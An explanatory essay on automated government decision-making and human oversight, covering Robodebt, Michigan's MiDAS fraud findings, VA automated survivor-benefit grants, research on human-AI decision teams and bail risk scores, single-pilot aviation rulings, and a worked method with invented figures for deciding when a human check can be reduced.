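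AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the royal commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase. Putting officers back would not have been enough, because staff who followed the new method by hand in a 2015 version of the scheme also relied on the tax figure when someone did not reply. The older check could catch the error because it used employers' records, which show what a person earned and when. In Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a Senate committee said the department had "largely" outsourced this checking to the recipients.

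Glenn describes six complaints in which a fresh look at the evidence reduced a debt. The debts fell 92% in total, from A$20,597 to A$1,717. These people had complained, so the 92% is not an error rate for the whole scheme. In one case, Mr S, a casual security guard, had confirmed his annual income online because the total was right. The software averaged it and produced a debt of A$3,777, which fell to zero once he supplied more detail about his earnings.

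Ms D asked online for a reassessment. She said she received a text message at 2 a.m. the next day saying that the department had upheld the debt. An officer later recalculated the debt from her payslips and reduced it from A$2,203 to A$332.

An officer could also repeat the machine's mistake. Ms H had left a job in November, but the tax record showed her working there all year. An officer decided that she had worked the full year even though she sent bank statements and an employment contract. The department later accepted that this was wrong.

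### Accurate by the department's own data

Glenn nevertheless concluded in April 2017 that the debts were accurate, "based on the information which is available to [the department]". By that standard, the student's false debt of A$3,200 would count as accurate, because the department did not have her payslips.

He was also reassured that about 20% of discrepancies turned out not to be debts once the department had heard from the person, about the same share as under the old system. That comparison is weak because only people who replied with an explanation could count towards the 20%, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% had made contact. Under the old system, an officer could ask the employer when the person did not reply, whereas under Robodebt the department usually raised a debt. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online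 system.

Glenn asked whether the department had estimated how many debts were too high, and it had not. He suggested that it test "a sizeable sample" of debts, including those of people who had never replied. This would have been a sample re-decision, and if the reviewers had obtained pay records from employers, they could have measured how many debts averaging had created. In the Parliament of Australia's *Conclusions and recommendations*, a Senate committee went further and recommended putting the scheme on hold until the department had corrected its unfair procedures, but the scheme continued.

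### Warnings and rulings that changed nothing

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, gave the first legal warning in late 2014, before the scheme began. They advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that reached Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that the scheme needed no new legislation. When the Ombudsman's office asked about the legal position in 2017, officials dismissed the 2014 advice by claiming that the proposal had since changed. The royal commission found this claim untrue.

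The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official intentionally misled the policy department while it was preparing the proposal, and that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people whom the royal commission had referred to the Commission. The Commission did not refer anyone for prosecution because key admissions would be inadmissible in a criminal trial. An outside check such as the Ombudsman's is not fully independent if officials choose which documents the checker receives, because they can then steer the conclusion.

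People could appeal their debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove that anyone owed money. The department should have referred these rulings to the policy department, which could have considered an appeal. Instead, it did what the tribunal ordered in each case, usually by finding other evidence of the person's income, and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this first level, so other people with similar debts were unlikely to learn about the rulings.

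The department used the same approach in the Federal Court. When Masterton challenged her debt in 2019, the department recalculated it as nil, hoping to end the case before the court ruled on averaging. That September, the Solicitor-General advised the government that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government settled a second case, *Amato*, and accepted a court declaration to that effect. On 19 November 2019, it announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged tax data. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts.

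The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that senior officials be told of every tribunal decision that raises a significant legal or policy question, and that the tribunal's successor publish such decisions. It also recommended that independent experts be able to examine the rules behind automated decisions, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit them. According to Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle. The recommendation on tribunal decisions most directly addresses the gap that let the department obey each ruling and still keep the unlawful method.

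### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan introduced its unemployment insurance software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), in 2013. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the software could flag a suspicious claim, find the claimant guilty of fraud and set the penalty without any decision by staff. Penalties could be four times the disputed amount, and the state seized wages and tax refunds to collect them.

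Michigan Public (2015) reported that two professors had warned the US Department of Labor about MiDAS. One of them said it issued far more fraud findings per case than staff once had. Staff might have sent one notice explaining why someone did not qualify, but MiDAS could send five or six, then a separate fraud accusation for each.

After the state stopped making automatic findings, its staff reviewed the old ones in several batches.

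| When the state reported the result | How the agency had originally decided | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Software alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017 | Software, with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017, final count | Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017, final count | Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The well-known figure of 93% therefore covers only the first batch. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state reviewed 22,427 of 53,633 flagged cases and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93% of those reviewed. The Associated Press (2017) reported that software alone had handled this batch. If all of it is included in the final count of 40,195 computer-only findings, staff reversed about 74% of the others, a lower rate than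 in the first batch.

A reversed finding does not always mean that the person was owed the money. According to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), most people whose fraud findings were reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. This is only a limited defence of the agency, because an honest mistake does not justify an accusation of fraud or the penalty that goes with it.

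Some of the supposed overpayments were doubtful as well, because Michigan had also averaged wages over each quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost her job would appear to have earned $500 in each of its 13 weeks, including the weeks for which she claimed benefits. Averaging accounted for 72% of the 6,872 reversals announced in May 2017, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied week-by-week wage records, which many employers were slow to do. Some reversals therefore show only that the state could not prove its accusation.

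All 6,872 of those cases had involved staff. In the final count, findings handled by an investigator were about half as likely to be reversed as those made by software alone. This suggests that the investigators helped, although they may also have received stronger cases. But a reversal rate of 44% is still very high, and averaged wages are a common cause of error that an investigator cannot detect from the same quarterly total.

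Appeals alone would have missed most of the errors. Appeals had resolved 4,955 fraud findings, about 7% of the total. Staff later reversed about 44,000, or 70%, of the 62,784 findings that nobody appealed (WKAR, 2017).

### How Michigan restored its staff decisions

The agency could have acted sooner. Government Technology reports that, according to state records, officials should have known about a problem with the data more than a year before August 2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) also reports that the fund that received penalties and interest from people accused of fraud grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. Someone should have decided a sample of cases again before attributing this roughly fiftyfold growth to a rise in fraud, even though such a rise was conceivable.

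From August 2015, the agency required trained staff to decide every accusation of fraud. But in May 2016, a lawyer at the Sugar Law Center, which was suing the state alongside several claimants, said that the agency "continues to auto-adjudicate fraud cases", according to Michigan Public (2016). An auditor could have settled the question by checking who signed each finding, how long that person had the file open and what evidence they added.

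The federal lawsuit produced firmer commitments. In January 2017, a judge approved an agreement that stopped the state from collecting money on these findings until staff had reviewed and upheld each one (Associated Press, 2017). *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) sets out the later settlement, which requires staff to review potential fraud, make reasonable attempts to reach the claimant, and send findings by post as well as email. The agency must also obtain wage records that show what a person earned in a particular week, and delay collection during appeals.

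The term about weekly wages is the most useful because it gives the reviewer evidence that can contradict the software. By August 2017, the state was refunding more than $20.8 million and had dropped criminal charges against 186 people. A separate class action in the state courts sought compensation.

### Survivor benefits granted by software

The VA makes monthly payments to the families of veterans who died of a condition connected to their military service. In the traditional process, one official gathers the evidence and another decides the claim. The VA began phasing in an automated process in 2020 to make decisions faster and more consistent. The software scans documents such as the application and the death certificate, and applies fixed rules. If the claim meets the rules, the software grants the benefit, authorises the payment and writes the letter without anyone reading the claim.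 A person still decides the VA's disability claims.

When the software cannot grant a claim, it passes the claim to staff, so it never refuses anyone outright. This is a sensible protection against wrongful denials. But nobody checks for wrongful grants before the money goes out, and a survivor can still receive too little.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (April 2026) covered an estimated 8,100 grants made between September 2023 and August 2024. Reviewers drew two random samples of 80, one of claims in which high blood pressure had caused or contributed to the death and one of claims with other causes of death. They sampled the high blood pressure claims separately because early tests had suggested more errors there.

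The evidence supported most of the grants, but the inspector general estimates that at least 8,000 of the 8,100 decisions or letters had a legal or procedural fault. Some faults were minor, such as internal summary sheets that listed a veteran's conditions in the wrong order. Others could hurt the survivor later. All 160 sampled decisions failed to list the evidence properly, and most named only the death certificate. In 145 cases, the letter left out findings in the survivor's favour. The law requires the VA to state these findings, which bind later decision-makers unless there is a clear error. A survivor who does not know about them may have to argue the same point again.

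Payment errors were much rarer; the reviewers found nine in the 160 cases. In some claims, the software had granted the benefit without medical evidence linking the death to military service or had not verified that the claimant was eligible. In others, it had set the wrong start date or had not paid a surviving spouse the extra amount for a caregiver.

The inspector general's statistician weighted the two samples to match the caseload and estimated that 418 decisions, about 5%, had a payment error. Because the sample contained so few errors, the 90% confidence interval ran from 124 to 713. The inspector general therefore reported cautious lower limits of 2% of decisions and $2.7 million in improper payments, including underpayments. The best estimate of improper payments was $6.7 million.

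These figures show that the VA's own quality checks missed a fault that affected nearly every case. The reviewers sampled only automated grants, so they could not tell whether officials would have made fewer payment errors.

### A checklist based on the software's rules

The VA checked the quality of its automated decisions with a weaker checklist than it used for decisions by staff. For staff decisions, reviewers ask whether the summary of evidence is complete, whether the official did the necessary research and whether the decision is appropriate. For automated decisions, they mainly asked whether the software had extracted the data correctly, followed its rules and reached the intended result. They did not have to check the list of evidence or the favourable findings, so a letter could pass review without meeting legal requirements.

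In April 2020, an analyst reported in the VA's defect-tracking system that automated decisions listed only the death certificate. The Pension and Fiduciary Service, which had developed the rules, took no action, saying that the letter would list the application. The VA closed the defect the same month. The inspector general's team found the fault again in the 2023–24 sample, and found similar errors in 20 more decisions from September and October 2025. The Pension and Fiduciary Service had also developed the checklist, so nobody outside the service had to agree that the defect was harmless.

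In its comments on the report, the VA argued that the two checklists should never be identical, because the one for staff is meant to find variation between people, which fixed rules do not produce. This is a fair reason to review fewer automated cases, since a reviewer does not need hundreds of letters to find an omission that the software makes in every one. But the reviewer does need to compare at least a few letters with the law, and the checklist for automated cases did not include that step.

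The VA also expressed "significant concerns" about how the reviewers had concluded that high-blood-pressure claims were more prone to error. The inspector general replied that they had reached no such conclusion and had sampled more of those claims only to test a suspicion. The weighting kept the extra cases from distorting the totals. The VA also maintained that its decisions met all legal requirements because the rules set no minimum number of favourable findings. However, its own pension staff had agreed in May 2025 that the letters did not give proper notice of those findings.

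The most important disagreement concerned the PACT Act of 2022. The act required the VA to send Congress a plan for modernising its computer systems and to explain how the plan would incorporate certain principles. Under these principles, automation "should not be end-to-end", claims processors should continue to make the decisions to approve claims, and automation should not weaken claimants' right to due process or proper notice.

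VA lawyers advised in August 2022 that "should" expresses an aspiration, that the act requires only a description of how the VA intends to incorporate the principles, and that it does not prevent the VA from paying some survivor benefits automatically. They may be right about the wording, but even on their reading the VA had to describe what it was doing. Neither the plan of March 2023 nor the supplement of December 2024 disclosed that software granted some of these claims with no human involvement, so Congress did not know about the exception and could not object to it.

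The VA accepted the three recommendations at least in part. It promised a revised checklist, promised better letters by the end of October 2026, and said it was considering what to do about the plan. In May 2026, the VA Office of Inspector General's summary page for *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* still listed all three as open. None of the recommendations requires an official to look at each grant before payment.

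When a benefit mostly goes to the right people, reading every claim before granting it might delay many grieving families to prevent a few errors. Checking a blind sample would take less work. The VA makes about 675 of these grants a month. If 5% have a payment error, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one error. Reviewers could re-decide those 59 claims from the original evidence and check the letters against the law.

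### What carries over to AI

The royal commission described Robodebt's software as business rules with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Such software repeats a mistake exactly, as it did in the VA's lists of evidence, so an auditor can often find the cause by reading the rules. An AI model that wrote the letters might leave out a marriage certificate in one case and misdescribe it in the next, so an auditor would need larger samples and the stored outputs.

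AI would not have solved the problem of missing evidence in Australia or Michigan. A model trained on pay records might learn that students earn more in the holidays, and its estimates would probably be closer than those made by splitting annual income evenly across fortnights. But only a record for a particular fortnight can show what a student earned in it. Better estimates could even delay the discovery of the fault, since fewer people would receive obviously absurd debts.

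### Warning signs the cases share

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | VA survivor benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people did before | Officers read the file, contacted the person and could ask the employer for pay records | Staff decided whether a claimant had committed fraud | One official gathered the evidence and another decided |
| What the agency removed, and why | Those inquiries, to save money | The staff decision, during a national drive against benefit fraud | Both officials when the rules allow a grant, to save time |
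| What went wrong | Averaging created false debts | Most fraud findings failed on review, many because of averaged wages | Nearly all decisions or letters had faults, and about 5% of grants had payment errors |
| Who found it | Government lawyers, recipients, welfare groups and tribunal members | Claimants and their lawyers, two professors and a congressman | An analyst, then the inspector general |
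| How long it took | Five years from the first legal warning to the end of the method | 22 months of automatic findings, then two years to review them | More than five years from the first report, with similar errors still present in late 2025 |
| What changed | No debts based solely on averages; refunds | Staff decide every accusation of fraud; refunds | The VA promised better letters and a better checklist, but no human decision on each grant |

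In Australia and Michigan, a sudden rise in adverse decisions, or in the money they brought in, was visible before anyone had measured the error rate. Managers may see such a rise as proof that the software is finding what people missed. Before accepting that explanation, an auditor should ask for a random sample of cases to be decided again by people who can't see the original decisions, especially if the agency has already budgeted for the money.

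Another sign is that the agency stops collecting evidence it used to require. Australia's benefits agency stopped asking employers for pay records and left people to find their own, often years later. This put them in much the same position as the Post Office managers who had to dispute Horizon's figures without access to its logs. An auditor can list every document officials used to consult and ask which ones anyone still reads.

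An accuracy figure is suspect if it only compares the software's output with its own data or rules. Robodebt's debts and the VA's grants both passed that kind of test. The auditor should ask what evidence from outside the system could have shown a decision to be wrong, and how often anyone looked at it.

Agencies also corrected known errors one at a time or closed the reports of them. The Australian department corrected the debts of people who won at the tribunal, and the VA closed its analyst's report within a month. For each successful appeal and each closed defect, agencies should record who searched for similar cases and what they found. If the team that owns the software can close defects alone, someone outside the team should re-examine a sample of the defects it closed.

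Finally, the people who approve or oversee a system may not know that the agency has removed the human check. Australia's Cabinet did not hear about averaging, and Congress did not hear about grants made entirely by software. An auditor can compare what the agency told its overseers with the case files of a few real claims, and note each step where the agency described a person's involvement but the file shows none.

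## Deciding when a check can be reduced or ended

Australia and Michigan removed their checks without testing what would happen. An agency still doesn't have to keep every check forever, and the case for ending some is stronger than supporters of human review tend to admit.

The obvious objection to reviewing every claim is the cost. Blind review of all 10,000 of the housing office's monthly claims takes about 3,300 staff hours. At 40 an hour, that is about 133,000 a month, enough to pay almost 900 more households the supplement of 150. Review also delays decisions. If each file waits five days for a reader, claimants wait 50,000 days in total, and if the software is right about 98% of claims, most of them are waiting for a decision that review won't change.

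Reviewers can also make decisions worse. Suppose the software gets 200 of the 10,000 claims wrong. The reviewers correct 140 of these, but get 588 (6%) of the other 9,800 wrong. If the reviewer's answer always overrides the software's, the office sends out 648 wrong decisions instead of 200. The reviewers would still be right 93.5% of the time, which would look good in an appraisal.

Finally, a human reviewer can give an agency an excuse to buy poor software. The agency would never let that software decide alone, but may buy it because a person will sign the decision letters.

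### People and AI together

Considerable research supports the second objection. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people and AI together performed 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two alone. The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions. Combinations did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. This is a problem for human review, because agencies usually buy software expecting it to be more accurate than their staff.

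Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (interval 0.18 to 0.52). If scores follow a bell curve, an average result for people with AI would beat about 36% of the results from the better of the two.

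Only 171 of the 1,955 results allow that second comparison, and they vary widely. They also mix accuracy with speed and creative quality, which matter differently to a benefit claimant. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage by hand and had an AI from another model family check more, but they acknowledge that models from different families may make similar errors. The benchmark is also slightly high, because it uses whichever party did better, possibly with some luck, while an agency has to choose before the results are in.

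Even with these reservations, two reviews of almost entirely different experiments both suggest that an agency should not assume that adding a person to good software improves decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues did find better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the finding was exploratory and the improvement may have other causes.

### Judges who override risk scores

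American judges often receive a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, and they are free to ignore it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and courts, describes a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues that compared judges' bail decisions with those of a machine-learning model. Following the model could have cut crime (measured mainly as missed court dates) by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. They seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people whose latest offence was minor.

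Such estimates are hard to make because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem by using the random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges.

Other tools have performed worse. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) presents what it calls the first randomised trial of risk scores with real judges. According to *Man and machine*, Ben-Michael and colleagues later found that the tool in this trial, the Public Safety Assessment, misclassified more defendants than judges did on their own, recommending cash bail for too many people who would not have reoffended.

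Judges also differ from one another. Rambachan reanalysed Kleinberg's data in 2024 and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Letting a model take over the decisions where those mistakes occurred was a clear improvement, but whether it was better to let the model take over every decision depended on how one weighs crime against jailing. Other research covered by the review found that judges often override the algorithm and that a minority of them do better than it does. An agency that finds harmful overrides should therefore check which officials make them, and on which claims, before it bans all overrides.

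### Green's case against oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that most research contradicts the policies' assumption that people can oversee algorithms reliably. Judges in several American jurisdictions often override recommendations to release defendants, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

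Green also argues that human oversight protects the people who chose the algorithm from blame. Austria's employment service promoted its algorithm as precise and objective, then answered critics by calling it a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. After the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, yet his department had chosen to use face recognition software that, by his own account, was wrong 96% of the time. Green says officials who don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it.

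He proposes that institutions approve algorithms in two stages. The agency would first publish a written justification for using the algorithm in that decision, with experimental evidence that staff can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. Developers would test it with lay people, then with practitioners, before anyone used it on real cases. The public or an elected body would then review the justification and could reject it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does something similar for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use until the council approves it.

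Green accepts that when a decision needs little discretion, trustworthy software could make it almost alone, and too much human involvement might lower quality. But he says simply removing oversight is "certainly not" the answer.

Green is right that bad software should not be approved just because a person signs off on its answers. But his criticism is aimed at people who judge a case when the algorithm produces its answer, not at officials who re-decide a random sample of cases without seeing that answer. He wants agencies to keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm, and a blind sample would show whether the algorithm itself still works. Approval before launch cannot reveal a scanner fault that appears eighteen months later. The approving body also depends on honest information, which Australia's Cabinet did not get about Robodebt.

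### Finding faults without overruling

Experiments on combined judgment measure how well software performs at the time of the test. They cannot show what happens when an update or a new data feed breaks it, and a reviewer who is less accurate than working software may be much more accurate than broken software. De-Arteaga and colleagues remark that technical faults like the one behind Allegheny County's wrong risk scores are not uncommon, but that the county's openness about it was unusual.

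Reviewers are likely to spoil right answers mainly when they have the last word. In the housing office, the reviewers and the software disagree on 728 claims. The software is wrong on 140 of these and the reviewers are wrong on 588. Suppose an arbitrator decides the disputed claims and is right 95% of the time. About 36 of them would still be decided wrongly. Adding the 60 software errors that the reviewers missed gives 96 wrong decisions, less than half of the 200 that the software makes alone.

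The office could let every machine output stand and only count the disagreements. If a fault made the software wrong on 300 more claims, disagreements would rise from 728 to about 920. That is a far larger rise than chance would produce, so the office would have a reason to look for the cause. Counting doesn't help an individual claimant until someone acts on the count, so it suits decisions where errors are small and reversible better than it suits evictions.

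### Keeping the second pilot

In European aviation, a proposal to reduce a human check led to a formal assessment. European airlines must have two pilots on every commercial jet. Aircraft manufacturers proposed letting one fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, so that airlines would need fewer pilots on long flights. The software involved was mostly conventional automation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots on duty.

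In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) drew on literature reviews, interviews, a survey and two simulator experiments. For each scenario in a flight, they asked what the second pilot contributes and what could replace that contribution. A colleague takes about 90 seconds on average to notice that a pilot is incapacitated, and the available sensors were less reliable than a colleague. A pilot who has just woken may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes.

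In one simulator session, a pilot flying alone during a medical emergency chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The pilots noticed the mistake only after the other pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. Crews handled an engine fire equally well with one pilot on duty or two. But Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that could fully replace one pilot checking another, and concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

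The experiments did not show that flying with one pilot is dangerous. One had few participants, and the manufacturers had not supplied details of the systems they planned. The report does not bind EASA. The second pilot was kept because the manufacturers' proposal needed evidence of equal safety, and that evidence was missing. Under Robodebt, by contrast, missing evidence counted against people who owed nothing.

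By January 2025, EASA had already postponed its decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). After the study, it paused the work until better cockpit technology exists (AIN, 2025, *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research*). Among other requirements, EASA first wants systems that manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and detect security threats (AVweb, *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*). None of the 12 new rulemaking tasks announced with EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) 2026* concerns flying with one pilot. The question will probably return, since Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA is moving towards specific requirements for AI in different areas of aviation.

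The United States, meanwhile, is restoring the requirement for a second pilot on certain Cessna Citation jets. The jets were designed for two pilots, but for 40 years FAA exemptions let one pilot fly them. In September 2026 the FAA announced that it would issue no more exemptions and would withdraw the existing ones. *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that roughly 1,250 aircraft are affected.

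National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) reports that CE-500s flown by one pilot had accidents at about twice the rate of other single-pilot Cessna jets. Because this compares different aircraft, it does not isolate the effect of removing the second pilot. The compliance findings are more informative. The exemptions came with conditions on training and testing, and a review that began in 2024 found incomplete records, training on the wrong equipment and falsified test records. The FAA withdrew or refused to extend 13 of 14 exemptions in one category because the holders had not answered its requests or had not met the conditions. When an agency allows a check to be reduced under certain conditions, it needs someone to inspect whether those conditions are still met.

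### How to reduce a check

The agency should first record how many confirmed errors the check has caught in each direction, what caused them, and how often reviewers rejected a correct output. A record with no caught errors proves little until the agency has tested the reviewers with planted cases.

It should then try both arrangements on the same cases. Suppose the housing office wants to stop reviewing renewals in which the claimant reports no change. It draws 2,000 of them at random, has officials decide them under the full check, and records what the software alone would have decided. Where the answers differ, a panel decides from the original evidence without knowing which answer is which. The panel should also re-decide some of the claims on which both agree, since both may be wrong. The comparison itself depends only on claims that one arrangement got right and the other got wrong:

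*difference in error rates = (b − c) ÷ n*

*margin of error = 1.96 × √(b + c) ÷ n*

Here *n* is the number of claims, *b* the number that only the software alone got wrong, and *c* the number that only the full check got wrong. If *n* is 2,000, *b* is 12 and *c* is 6, dropping the check adds 0.3 percentage points to the error rate, with a margin of about 0.4 either way, so the true increase is unlikely to exceed 0.7 points. If the office had decided to tolerate an increase of one point, dropping the check would pass the test. The office should set this limit beforehand, as the MASAI breast-screening trial did with its own. With 500 claims and the same proportions of errors, the upper limit would be 1.1 points and dropping the check would fail. The office should run the same test separately for wrongful grants and wrongful denials.

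It is sensible to reduce checks on unchanged renewals first if mistakes there are small and easy to correct. The office should keep reading every proposed refusal until it has tested refusals separately.

After the check is reduced, officials should keep re-deciding a random sample of claims for as long as the software is in use, without seeing its decisions. The sample has to include claims nobody else reads any more.

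Before reducing a check, the office should also put in writing what will bring the full check back. The full check should return if the sample contains more than an agreed number of serious errors, or if a month passes in which nobody does the sample. It should also return after a software update, a new data supplier or a change in the law, at least until a fresh comparison is complete. As with suspending the software, one senior person should be able to restore the check alone, but reducing it should take two. The reduction should also expire after perhaps two years unless someone renews it on new evidence. An expiry date might have shortened the 40 years in the FAA's case. The office also has to keep enough reviewers to restore the full check.

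### What a rare fault does to the sum

The housing office's finance director might now compare three options: no check, a blind sample of 300 claims a month, and blind review of all 10,000. All the figures are invented. The software gets 2% of claims wrong, the reviewers and the arbitrator perform as before, and an hour of their time costs 40. A wrong decision causes an average of 600 in losses to the claimant and the agency combined.

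Full review then costs 147,900 a month, including the cost of 364 hours of arbitration, and prevents about 104 wrong decisions, or 62,200 in harm. Reviewing only the sample also costs more than the harm it prevents, so dropping the check altogether looks cheapest.

The software may also develop a rare fault, on average once in five years, that makes it get 1,000 more claims wrong each month. Without a check, complaints take 18 months to expose the fault. By then the harm has reached 10.8 million, or 180,000 a month when spread over the 60 months between faults. With the sample, confirmed errors rise from about 4 to 24 in the first month, and the office stops the fault within two months. Full review stops it equally fast and also corrects about two-thirds of the wrong decisions before they go out.

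| Monthly cost | No check | Sample of 300 | Every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers and arbitrator | 0 | 4,400 | 147,900 |
| Harm from ordinary errors | 120,000 | 118,100 | 57,800 |
| Total without the rare fault | 120,000 | 122,500 | 205,700 |
| Expected harm from the rare fault | 180,000 | 20,000 | 6,700 |
| Total with the rare fault | 300,000 | 142,500 | 212,400 |

Dropping the check goes from the cheapest option to the most expensive, and checking a sample becomes the cheapest. Nobody can say how often such a fault will occur, but the office does not need a precise figure. On these assumptions, checking a sample is worth its cost if the fault happens at least about once every 300 years.

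The choice between checking a sample and reviewing every claim depends more on how much harm each error does. If a wrong decision costs more than about 1,170 on average, instead of 600, reviewing every claim becomes the cheapest option. The office should do this calculation separately for each type of claim. Where a mistake could do serious, irreversible harm, it should keep the full check whatever the result.

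The table assumes that the reviewers do not share the fault and that it is large enough to show up in the sample. A fault that affects only 20 claims a month would add less than one error to a sample of 300, and could last for years unless someone also sorted complaints and successful appeals by cause.
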